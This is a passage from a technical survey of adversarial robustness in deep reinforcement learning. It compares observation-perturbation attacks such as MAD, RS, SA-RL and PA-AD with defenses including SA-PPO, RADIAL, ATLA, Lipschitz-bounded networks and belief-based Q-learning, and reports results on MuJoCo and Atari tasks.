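With the agent's policy fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, the adversary's "action" is the report $\hat s$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A report of $\hat s$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability

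$$\hat P(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,P(s'|s,a).$$

Under the usual conditions, a worst-case adversary therefore always exists and can be deterministic. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train an attacker by treating the agent as part of the environment. This reduction assumes that the agent has no memory. If the agent remembers earlier reports, the adversary's state must also include the contents of that memory.

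With the adversary fixed, the agent faces the partially observable problem from the first section. When the true state is $s$, it sees $\hat s$ with probability $\nu(\hat s|s)$, so it generally needs memory to infer $s$.

The gridworld from the first section, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2021, illustrates both cases. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and each visit to a trap gives a reward of -1. The researchers computed the best ordinary policy exactly, from a table of states. They then solved the adversary's MDP against that policy, allowing the adversary to report any cell directly above, below, left or right of the true one. Under the resulting attack, the agent visits a trap repeatedly, so its undiscounted losses grow without limit, though its discounted losses cannot exceed 10 at the example's discount factor of 0.9.

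Next, they held this adversary fixed and gave the problem to SARSOP, a program that solves small partially observable problems. SARSOP produced a controller with eight internal states, which act as its memory. At each step, the controller picks an action based on its internal state and uses the new observation to select its next internal state. It reached the target with close to the full reward.

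Memory helps because a fixed adversary always reports the same false cell for a given true cell. Suppose the report "cell 5" can mean the agent is in cell 4 or cell 6. An agent that remembers being in cell 3 and moving one cell to the right knows it is in cell 4. But SARSOP computed the controller for one adversary, and a new adversary that plans against the controller could do more harm. The gridworld therefore shows that memory can defeat a known pattern of false reports, which is weaker than robustness to every pattern.

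SARSOP cannot handle simulated robots, so Zhang and colleagues gave their MuJoCo agents an LSTM for memory and alternated between updating the agent and the adversary.

### A weak policy or a brittle network

The gridworld agent failed because its policy was weak. It had learned the best action for each cell without allowing for errors in the reported cell. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a brittle network, which misreads an observation that still contains all the necessary information. In Pong, an agent needs the ball's position and speed. Noise too faint for a person to see can make the network extract the wrong values, although the ball is still visible.

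A brittle network can be accurate almost everywhere. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network picks the wrong action only in 20 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide. It is wrong in 0.2% of states, so it plays well, and random sensor noise rarely causes a mistake. But every state is within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so an adversary that can shift the observed state by up to 0.05 can cause a mistake at every step.

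Li and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In their example, a learned $Q$ can be as close to $Q^*$ as desired on average, and its policy can be nearly optimal, while almost every state still has a harmful observation within the budget. But if the largest error in $Q$ is small, only states near the true boundary between actions are vulnerable. Ordinary DQN training reduces an average error, which may help explain why agents trained to find the optimal policy are fragile.

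The two faults call for different remedies. A network that responds smoothly to its input is less brittle, and Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an attack can do little damage if the policy's action probabilities barely change within $B(s)$. Even with a smooth policy, the gridworld agent cannot tell which cell it is in, so it needs memory or a more cautious route. The ISA-MDP excludes weak policies by assuming that a false report never changes which action is best. Its claim that an agent can be made robust without losing performance therefore applies only to brittleness.

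### Six attacks as measuring instruments

Six attacks are common in tests on MuJoCo tasks:

- The random attack adds uniform noise within the budget to each coordinate. It optimizes nothing and needs no knowledge of the agent.
- The critic attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the value network (the "critic") that the agent learned in training. It takes gradient steps toward the report $\hat s$ whose action has the lowest value in the true state, $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, so it needs the weights of both the policy and the critic.
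- The MAD (maximal action difference) attack looks for the report that changes the agent's action distribution the most, as measured by the KL divergence between $\pi(\cdot|s)$ and $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$. It needs the policy's weights but no estimate of value, so it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.
- The RS (robust Sarsa) attack first runs the agent and learns a new estimate of $Q$ for its policy. A penalty keeps this estimate from changing abruptly between similar actions, which makes its gradients more reliable. The attacker then uses it in place of the agent's critic, so it needs the policy's weights and some experience but not the original critic.
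- The learned-adversary attack (SA-RL) trains a network by reinforcement learning to output the perturbation, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. It minimizes the agent's long-run return and needs only to run the agent, alter its observations, and record the states and rewards.
- PA-AD also minimizes long-run return, but it divides the work. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action, and an "actor" uses the policy's gradients to find a report within the budget that does so. It therefore needs the policy's weights.

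The critic attack works poorly on PPO agents because PPO learns the value of states, $V(s)$, rather than of actions. Testers instead search for the perturbed observation $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. But $V(\hat s)$ measures how bad it would be to be in $\hat s$, while the harm from the attack depends on how bad it is to act in $s$ as if it were $\hat s$. Withstanding the critic attack is therefore weak evidence that a PPO agent is robust.

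The critic, MAD and RS attacks choose each report without planning later ones. Suppose a robot stands at a junction of three corridors, worth 10, 8 and 6 if nothing is perturbed from then on. The corridor worth 8 runs past a trap, and the other two are safe. With an accurate value estimate, the RS attack steers the robot into the corridor worth 6, because it has the lowest value. An adversary that plans ahead steers the robot into the corridor worth 8 and then into the trap.

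SA-RL and PA-AD can both find this plan and, in theory, the worst adversary. In practice, their success depends on how well the attacker learns. SA-RL must choose a value for every coordinate of the observation, which is manageable for Hopper's 11 numbers but very hard for an image. PA-AD's director only has to choose among the agent's actions, and an Atari game has at most 18. Sun and colleagues gave both attackers the same number of training steps against an undefended DQN agent on Pong. The agent still scored 20 out of 21 under SA-RL but −21 under PA-AD.

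SA-RL is sometimes a stronger attack than PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, where observations have 17 coordinates, it drove the undefended agent to a lower return. A careful test therefore includes both attacks, each trained with several settings.

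## Penalizing policies that change sharply between nearby observations

Smoothness regularization makes a network less brittle by adding a penalty during training. The penalty grows with the difference between the agent's action at an observation and its actions at the allowed perturbations of that observation.

### A bound on the lost value

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave this penalty a theoretical basis. For any policy $\pi$, they compared the ordinary value $V$ with the value $\tilde V$ under the worst observation adversary, and proved that

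$$\max_s\left[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\text{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}.$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, $B(s)$ is again the set of allowed reports, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value.

The bound is very weak. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If the largest reward is 1 and false reports can change the action distribution by at most 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198. Rewards between −1 and 1 add up to a value between −100 and 100, so the loss can't exceed 200 even without the bound.

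A better proof could not improve the bound by much more than a factor of two here. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and −1 per step forever after. If it never takes a wrong action, its value is 100. An adversary that raises the probability of the wrong action from 0 to 0.01 lowers this value to −0.5. If a wrong action instead earns −1 on that step only, the same adversary lowers the value from 100 to 98. The action distribution changes equally in both tasks, so a bound based only on that change has to allow for the larger loss.

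Trained agents are also far outside the range where the theorem's bound is informative, so the theorem is a reason to try the penalty but guarantees almost nothing about the resulting agents. For their defended Hopper agent, Zhang and colleagues computed an upper limit of 0.12 on the KL divergence that a false observation can cause. That limit allows a total variation distance of about 0.2, at which the bound is about 3,900 times the largest reward.

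### Penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

In continuous tasks, PPO draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, but it is never more than $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, so a small KL divergence is enough. If $\Sigma$ is the same in every state, most of the terms in the KL divergence between two Gaussians cancel, which leaves the penalty

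$$\mathcal R_{\text{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

The penalty thus measures how much the action changes relative to the policy's randomness. If a false reading shifts the mean torque by 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 when the policy's standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.5 when it is 0.1.

DDPG always picks a single action, so any change at all gives a total variation distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the action. For two actions a small distance $d$ apart, the total variation is then about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. (The published constant is twice this, because the formula omits the one half in the definition of total variation, but the weight on the penalty absorbs the difference.) Up to constants, the penalty is the largest distance that a false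 report can move the action:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DDPG}}=\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert_2$$

For DQN, only a change in the highest-scoring action matters. Let $a^*$ be the best action at the true observation. The penalty is a hinge loss, which stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by a small margin $c$ at the worst allowed observation:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\right\}$$

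Adding these penalties to the ordinary training objectives gives the algorithms SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. All three let the agent learn something about the task before requiring full smoothness. SA-PPO raises the perturbation budget from zero over the first three quarters of training, while SA-DQN applies no penalty for the first quarter.

The theorem concerns the worst state, whereas the penalties add up the changes over the states in a batch of experience, so a sharp change in a rare state can have little effect on the total. Li and colleagues therefore designed variants of DQN and PPO that minimize an approximation to the largest error instead of an average.

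### Finding the worst observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over false observations, and training must re-estimate this maximum for every state in every batch. For PPO, ordinary gradient ascent that starts at the true observation never moves, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is therefore also zero.

One solution is to update the observation $\hat s$ with Langevin steps, the noisy gradient steps that Kamalaruban and colleagues used on network weights. The noise moves the search away from its starting point, and a projection after each step returns $\hat s$ to the allowed set. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG. Simulating the robot takes most of the training time, so ten steps make training less than ten times slower. The search may still miss the worst observation, which would make the penalty too low.

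A convex relaxation instead overestimates the range of possible outputs. It computes limits on the network's output over all allowed observations, and training lowers those limits. The simplest version passes intervals through the network. Suppose a reading lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units both copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

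Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with a tighter method that encloses each nonlinear unit between straight lines and tracks how units depend on the same input. This method gets the example right and takes a few times as long as running the network. Since the computed limit is never below the true maximum change, a low limit proves that the policy is smooth at that state. But a loose limit can penalize changes that no observation causes. On Atari games, training took about 15 hours for DQN, 40 for SA-DQN with a gradient search and 50 for SA-DQN with the relaxation.

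### The original results

The table gives returns under attack from the 2020 study. Each robot-task score is the lowest over five attacks: random, critic, MAD, RS, and a mix of MAD and RS. In the games, the attacker takes gradient steps toward any observation that changes the agent's action. The attack budgets are the same as in the first section, except on Ant (0.2) and InvertedPendulum (0.3).

| Task | Algorithm | No defense | Attacks on half of training steps | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, convex relaxation |
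|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 734 | 42 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 914 | −12 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 884 | 98 | 6,074 | 4,690 |
| Ant | DDPG | 142 | 31 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
| InvertedPendulum | DDPG | 92 | 39 | 423 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | DDPG | 790 | 837 | 1,210 | 1,986 |
| Pong | DQN | −21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 0 | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 56 | 9 | 1,006 | 1,232 |

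The penalty raised the return under attack on every task. On Pong, the agent went from losing every point to winning every point. The Humanoid agent kept 92% of its nominal return under the worst of the five attacks, while the Hopper agent kept only 40%. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per setting with PPO and SA-PPO, and the penalty improved the median and both quartiles of the returns under attack, so the gains were not due to one lucky run. Neither way of finding the worst observation was consistently better.

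The penalty's apparent protection depends on the attack. The MAD attack maximizes the same KL divergence that SA-PPO minimizes, so the agent is best prepared for it. With the gradient search, the defended Walker2d agent scored 4,756 under MAD but 2,468 under the mixture of MAD and RS, which also uses an estimate of which actions do harm. None of the five attacks uses a learned adversary, and learned adversaries later reduced the scores of agents of this kind further.

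### Why training on perturbed observations failed

An older and more obvious defense is to attack the agent while it trains. This works reasonably well for image classifiers, but the table shows that agents trained this way usually did worse than agents trained without a defense.

With PPO, the agents hardly learned the tasks. Hopper's nominal return was 174 when attacks hit half the training steps and 6 when they hit every step, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. DDPG agents often learned the tasks but did not become robust. A Hopper agent attacked on half its training steps had a nominal return of 2,694 but an attacked return of only 41. Even under the critic attack, which it had trained with, it scored 1,789, while an undefended agent scored 2,504.

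Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between reinforcement learning and classification. A slightly altered picture of a cat still has the label "cat", so a classifier can learn the right answer from it. A reinforcement learning agent has no labels and has to discover good actions by trial and error. An attack early in training can keep it from reaching the states where good actions lead to reward. The attack also makes the agent's experience inconsistent, because the same observation can now come from different true states, in which the same action has different results.

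The smoothness penalty probably avoids both problems because the agent gathers its experience from true observations. Training uses the perturbed observations only to compare the network's outputs.

### Smoothness as an aid to learning

At about the same time, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced nearly the same penalty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, but their aim was to help agents learn from less experience. They expected good policies to be smooth because bodies in MuJoCo obey smooth physical laws, so a penalty on sharp changes would save the agent from searching through policies that aren't smooth.

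For TRPO, their method averages the KL divergence in both directions. For Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, the two directions are equal, so the penalty is the same as SA-PPO's up to a constant. For DDPG, they penalize either the squared change in the action or the squared change in the value estimate $Q(s,a)$ when $s$ changes and $a$ is fixed. The second option is less direct because, when two actions have nearly equal values, the highest-valued action can still change abruptly even if the value estimate is smooth.

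Over ten training runs per task, the penalty raised TRPO's average return on Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. In separate tests on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, it also slowed the drop in return as observation errors grew. But the adversarial errors in those tests maximized the change in action, so they have the same weakness as MAD when used to test a smoothness penalty.

### Penalizing only harmful changes

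The penalty in SA-PPO treats every change of action as equally bad. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, which accounts for how much a change would reduce the reward. RADIAL's training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss computed from interval bounds.

For DQN, let $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ be the lowest and highest scores that the bounds allow within the budget. If the agent takes action $a$, the adversarial loss adds up the following term over the other actions $y$:

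$$D_y\cdot\max\left\{0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12D_y\right\},\qquad D_y=\max\{0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\}$$

The part in braces measures how far the two ranges overlap, plus a safety margin. The factor $D_y$ gives more weight to worse actions. Suppose that moving up in Pong scores 5, moving down 3 and staying still 4.9, and that a false image can change each score by up to 0.8. Moving down adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the loss. The range for staying still overlaps much more, but it adds only 0.1 × 1.55 ≈ 0.16 because the agent loses little by choosing that action.

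If an action the agent tried in training turned out better than average, RADIAL's loss for PPO uses the lowest probability that a false observation could give that action. If the action turned out worse, the loss uses the highest. This makes the loss an upper bound on PPO's ordinary loss under any allowed perturbation.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL with SA-DQN after training both at a budget of 1/255. The table gives returns under attacks at that budget and at larger ones.

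| Game | SA-DQN, 1/255 | SA-DQN, 3/255 | SA-DQN, 5/255 | RADIAL, 1/255 | RADIAL, 3/255 | RADIAL, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −20 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

The methods perform similarly at the perturbation budget used in training. At larger budgets, RADIAL does far better on Pong and RoadRunner. It also trained faster, taking 17 hours compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

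The attack in these games is fairly weak, however. It is designed to change the agent's action, whether or not the new action is worse, and it sometimes raised the score slightly. Undefended agents trained with A3C, an algorithm related to PPO, scored 21 on Pong and 1,103 on BankHeist under attacks of size 1/255, almost the same as without an attack. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that A3C's more random training and a different network design explain this. Some of the fragility of undefended DQN agents may therefore come from DQN itself.

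On MuJoCo tasks, the RADIAL study used only the MAD attack. On Walker2d at a budget of 0.075, RADIAL scored 4,475 and SA-PPO scored 3,264. The two were close on Hopper, and SA-PPO was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah at 0.15. At 0.075, the undefended HalfCheetah agent outscored both, with 5,179. Because the study did not include the RS attack, these results are weak evidence of which defense is stronger.

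Oikarinen and colleagues also trained agents on 200 levels of games with computer-generated levels, then attacked the agents on new levels. Under attack at 5/255 on Fruitbot, RADIAL scored 25.8 and ordinary PPO 8.5, though both scored about 26 without an attack. On Jumper, RADIAL scored only 3.6 to PPO's 3.2. Smoothness learned on one set of levels can evidently carry over to others, but it protects only against the kind of error that the budget describes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that SA-DQN and RADIAL agents can be less robust than undefended ones to changes in brightness, contrast or rotation.

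### Networks that cannot change sharply

A penalty makes the network smooth near the states in its training data and promises nothing elsewhere. A Lipschitz-bounded network is smooth everywhere by construction. Its output $f$ satisfies

$$\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2$$

for every pair of inputs, where the designer picks the limit $L$ before training.

Computing the smallest valid $L$ for a network is NP-hard, so designers use an upper bound. The simplest bound is the product of the largest stretch each layer can produce. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. Spectral normalization, which scales every layer to a largest stretch of 1, relies on this bound and often yields a network much flatter than $L$ requires. "Sandwich" layers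 use a tighter bound that lets individual layers stretch more as long as the whole network stays within $L$.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares these designs, first on agents trained to swing a pendulum upright. The unconstrained agent scored −153 and one with Sandwich layers and $L=4$ scored −157, so the constraint lowered the score only slightly. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, or under a small attack, the constrained agent could still hold the pendulum up, but the unconstrained agent could not.

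At $L=3$, performance fell even without an attack. Although the physics of this task is smooth, the best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, so too strict a limit rules out every good policy.

On Pong, Sandwich networks with $L=10$ withstood much stronger noise and attacks than an ordinary network, but $L=5$ was too strict, at least for the training time allowed. Spectral normalization never produced a winning agent with $L$ at 20 or below, so the type of layer mattered as much as the value of $L$.

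The guarantees for these networks use Euclidean distance, whereas most attacks limit the change to each pixel separately. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ moves the image a distance of $84\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is much weaker against such attacks. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces SortRL, a network in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any pixel. An attack that changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can therefore lower the best action's score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise another's by at most $\varepsilon$, so the best action stays the best if it leads by more than $2\varepsilon$.

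Training the SortRL network directly with reinforcement learning is unstable, so Nie and colleagues train an ordinary agent first. They then teach the SortRL network to copy that agent's actions and to score each copied action well above the alternatives.

Their stated goal is a lead of at least $2\varepsilon$ in every state, but the ties described in the previous section make this impossible in a connected state space unless the agent always takes the same action.

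### A smooth path past a hazard

Even a perfectly smooth policy can be dangerous. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home that are equally good without an attack, one of which passes close to a bomb. A smoothness penalty only keeps changes in the policy's actions small, and on the route near the bomb even a very small change of direction is fatal.

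More smoothness may not help. Suppose a robot tries to stay 4 cm from an edge by correcting a fixed fraction of the error it observes at each step. If an adversary adds 5 cm to every reading, the robot moves toward the position where its sensor reads 4 cm, which is 1 cm beyond the edge. A robot that corrects half the error falls on the third step. Correcting a tenth instead makes the policy five times smoother, but only delays the fall to the sixteenth step.

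A robot that aimed to stay 10 cm away would settle at 5 cm under the same attack and never fall. Its steering would respond to false readings as strongly as the other robot's, so both would incur the same smoothness penalty. Training can favor the safer distance only if it accounts for where the false readings eventually lead the robot.

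## Alternating training with learned observation adversaries

An agent can learn to keep a safer distance from a hazard by training against an adversary that plans ahead. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which resembles RARL except that the adversary changes the agent's observations instead of applying forces to its body.

### How ATLA works

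If either the agent or the adversary stays fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the other. ATLA therefore alternates between them:

1. Freeze the agent and run it under attack. At each step, the adversary's network sees the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$.
2. Clip each coordinate of $\Delta$ to the budget and add the result to $s$. With a budget of 0.05, an output of 0.2 shifts a reading by only 0.05. The agent sees the perturbed observation $\hat s$ and acts on it.
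3. Update the adversary with PPO, using the negative of the agent's reward.
4. Freeze the adversary, collect new episodes, and update the agent with PPO on the perturbed observations.
5. Repeat from step 1.

Training PPO under gradient-based attacks had mostly failed. ATLA's adversary starts with random weights, so the agent faces weak attacks first, which probably helps. Learning is still harder than in ordinary PPO. On three of the four test tasks, ATLA trained for 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for 2 million, and ATLA sometimes needed a larger entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring.

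PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it led to more reward than the agent's value network predicted. The true state $s$ is available in simulation and could be used to calculate the advantage. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents did worse when $s$ replaced the perturbed observation $\hat s$ in training the policy and the advantage estimates. Against a fixed adversary, the agent's problem is partially observable, so an action's advantage should compare its result with what the agent could expect given $\hat s$.

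Suppose the adversary reports cell 5 whenever the agent is in cell 4 or cell 6, and the best move is right from cell 4 and left from cell 6. An agent that trains on true states learns these two moves but never learns how to respond to "cell 5", which is all it will see in either cell under attack. The example explains the effect on the advantage estimates less well, because a value network that sees the true state can still provide a fair baseline. Peng and colleagues successfully used a value network that received simulator parameters the policy could not see. The reported finding covers both changes together, so it does not show how much the advantage estimates matter alone.

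### What each part contributes

An agent with memory can sometimes tell cell 4 from cell 6 by recalling where it was before. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained LSTM agents and tested them against LSTM adversaries. In a third version, they added the smoothness penalty from SA-PPO.

Each score in the table comes from the agent with median robustness out of 21. It is that agent's lowest average return under six types of attack: random, critic, MAD, RS, learned-adversary and "snooping". The snooping attack trains a copy of the agent from recorded behavior, computes a MAD attack on the copy, and feeds the resulting observations to the real agent. The RS attack used 30 value estimates per agent, and the learned-adversary attack used 100 to 200 adversaries.

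| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| PPO trained under the critic attack | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| Smoothness penalty (SA-PPO) | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

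Memory alone gave almost no protection. This is unsurprising, since training only on true observations gives an agent no incentive to learn to discount them. When combined with ATLA, memory raised the return under attack on every task, including from 33 to 716 on Ant.

Adding the smoothness penalty raised Ant's score to 3,765 but barely changed Walker2d's. An adversary that can alter Ant's 111 readings probably has more ways to exploit a brittle network than one that can alter Walker2d's 17, which would explain why the penalty helped more on Ant. On Hopper, the penalty alone did not match ATLA with memory at any strength tested, and the largest penalty cut the nominal return to 1,436.

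Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but SA-PPO scores higher on all four tasks in their table. The table also has no agent with memory and the penalty that was trained without an adversary, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of the agent in the last row over SA-PPO comes from ATLA and how much from memory.

The researchers selected the median of the 21 agents by ranking their scores under the random, critic, MAD and RS attacks, and ran the learned-adversary attack only on that agent. It may not be the median under the strongest attack.

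Robustness also fluctuated during training. The Hopper agent with memory and the penalty scored 3,181 under the RS attack after 80% of training, but 2,244 at the end. The Walker2d agent's score fell from 1,744 to 739 between 40% and 60% of training, then rose to 3,239. Alternating updates can cycle, as in the example of the robot that leans into the wind, so the result may depend on when training stops.

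### Training against PA-AD

Sun and colleagues replaced ATLA's adversary with PA-AD and called the method PA-ATLA. PA-AD needs the agent's weights, but these are always available during training. On Ant, PA-AD's director outputs 8 numbers, one per motor, while ATLA's adversary outputs 111.

This makes the adversary somewhat faster to train. Five million steps on Ant took 3.8 hours with PA-AD and 4.9 hours with the learned-adversary attack. PA-AD also depends less on its settings, which may be a larger advantage. When Sun and colleagues tried 216 settings of the learned-adversary attack on an undefended walker, only one brought the return below 2,000, compared with about a fifth of the PA-AD settings. A tester can train hundreds of adversaries and keep the best, but alternating training relies on a single adversary, so poorly chosen settings leave the agent with a weak opponent.

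After half the usual training on Ant, PA-ATLA scored higher than ATLA under the learned-adversary attack (2,685 versus 2,208), even though ATLA trains against this attack. With full training, each method did better against its own kind of adversary. On Hopper, ATLA scored 1,772 under the learned-adversary attack and 1,232 under PA-AD, while PA-ATLA scored 1,529 and 2,521, respectively.

### The cost, and signs of overfitting

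Both methods need separate episodes for the agent and the adversary, which Liang and colleagues estimate doubles the computation and experience required. An algorithm such as SAC normally needs less experience because it reuses old episodes, but in alternating training an old episode shows how an earlier agent responded to an earlier adversary, so it can mislead both. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives this as the reason earlier alternating methods used only algorithms that learn from fresh experience. Its own method does not train a separate adversary. Because the adversary's value is the negative of the agent's value under attack, one estimate can serve both.

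In 2022, Liang and colleagues published pictures of a PA-ATLA walker that had learned to hop on one leg. They suggest it may have overfitted to its training adversary, since their own agent, trained without one, learned to lower its body instead. The gait alone is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning often produces odd gaits without an adversary. The Hopper scores are better evidence, since they show that protection against one learned adversary carries over only partly to another.

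### Tracking the possible true states

Another approach is to infer the true state from the reports. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set $M_t$ of all the states the agent could be in. (They are not the Sun and Zheng who developed PA-AD.) After each action, the agent updates the set using the dynamics and the new report:

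$$M_{t+1}=\{s':P(s'|s,a_t)>0\text{ for some }s\in M_t\}\cap B(\hat s_{t+1})$$

Here $B(\hat s)$ contains every state within the budget of the report $\hat s$. The agent then picks the action with the best worst case over the set:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\min_{m\in M_t}Q(m,a)$$

Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells, and the adversary may report the true cell or a neighboring one. The first report is cell 5, so the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves right, to cell 5, 6 or 7. A second report of cell 5 rules out cell 7. The robot moves right again, to cell 6 or 7, and a report of cell 8 leaves only cell 7.

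The earlier gridworld controller relied on one adversary's pattern of false reports. This method works against any pattern within the budget, but the agent must know the budget or an upper limit on it and have access to true states during training. Computing the exact set of possible states also requires known dynamics. For continuous states, Sun and Zheng instead train a recurrent network to propose possible states. The network is trained on random attacks, so its proposals aren't guaranteed to include the true state when an adversary chooses the reports.

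The version for video games uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Small changes to individual pixels usually create a frame that the game could never produce, and the model turns it back into a plausible one. This version can be used without knowing the budget, but it might not help against an attacker that draws the ball in a different, equally plausible place.

On a continuous gridworld with a large attack budget, the belief-based agent scored 177 under PA-AD, compared with −36 for DQN and −68 for SA-DQN. Its nominal return of 163 was close to DQN's 157. Under a gradient attack, removing either part of the method lowered the score, from 176 to 46 without the worst-case rule and to −71 without the belief.

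On Pong, with changes of up to 15/255 per pixel, the diffusion-based agent scored 19.3 under PA-AD, while SA-DQN scored −20. The diffusion model accounted for nearly all of this advantage, since it scored 18.8 without the worst-case rule. Each score is an average over only ten episodes. Sun and Zheng left open whether an attacker could exploit the agent's belief.

### Attackers that know the belief

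Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained attackers that see the agent's set of possible states. They used a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 at a bomb and −1 for every other step, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The belief-based agent averaged −159 against attackers that did not see the set and −435 against those that did.

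The researchers also asked whether the protection comes from the learned values or from the worst-case rule used after training. The table gives averages over 500 training runs. The fourth column uses attackers trained against the same kind of agent. If the agent uses a set, these attackers see it. The last column takes each run's lowest score across 21 attackers and a test with no attack, then averages those scores over the runs.

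| Training | Action choice after training | Nominal return | Return under matched attackers | Lowest of 22 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | highest value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | highest value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | best worst case over the set | −687 | −435 | −744 |

Pessimistic training gave no protection without the worst-case rule, so a designer cannot save computation by dropping the set and the rule after training. Venkatesh and colleagues found the same pattern on a continuous version of the grid.

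The belief-based agent did worse with no attacker than under attack, because true reports can be less informative than false ones. If the robot in the row of cells had received the true reports 5, 6 and 7, three cells would still have been possible after each one. On the 5-by-5 grid, the agent had an average of 3.6 possible cells without an attacker and 2.5 under attack. Because several cells were still possible, and some were often next to the bomb, the agent became so cautious that about 70% of episodes without an attacker ran to the 1,000-step limit.

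An error of one cell is large on such a small grid. On the continuous version, where the budget was half the length of a step, the belief-based agent had a nominal return of 3.7, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent. Under learned attackers, their returns were 1.3 and −18.1. The belief-based agent used the true dynamics to track its possible positions, which a real robot could not do exactly.

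### Penalizing actions that depend on the report being true

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, use beliefs during training only. Their adversarial counterfactual error is the difference between a policy's value without an adversary and its value with one. Computing it exactly requires the dynamics, so they train a network to estimate a substitute:

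$$\delta(\hat s)=R(\hat s,a)-\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\hat s)}[R(s,a)]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\delta(\hat s')],\qquad a=\pi(\hat s)$$

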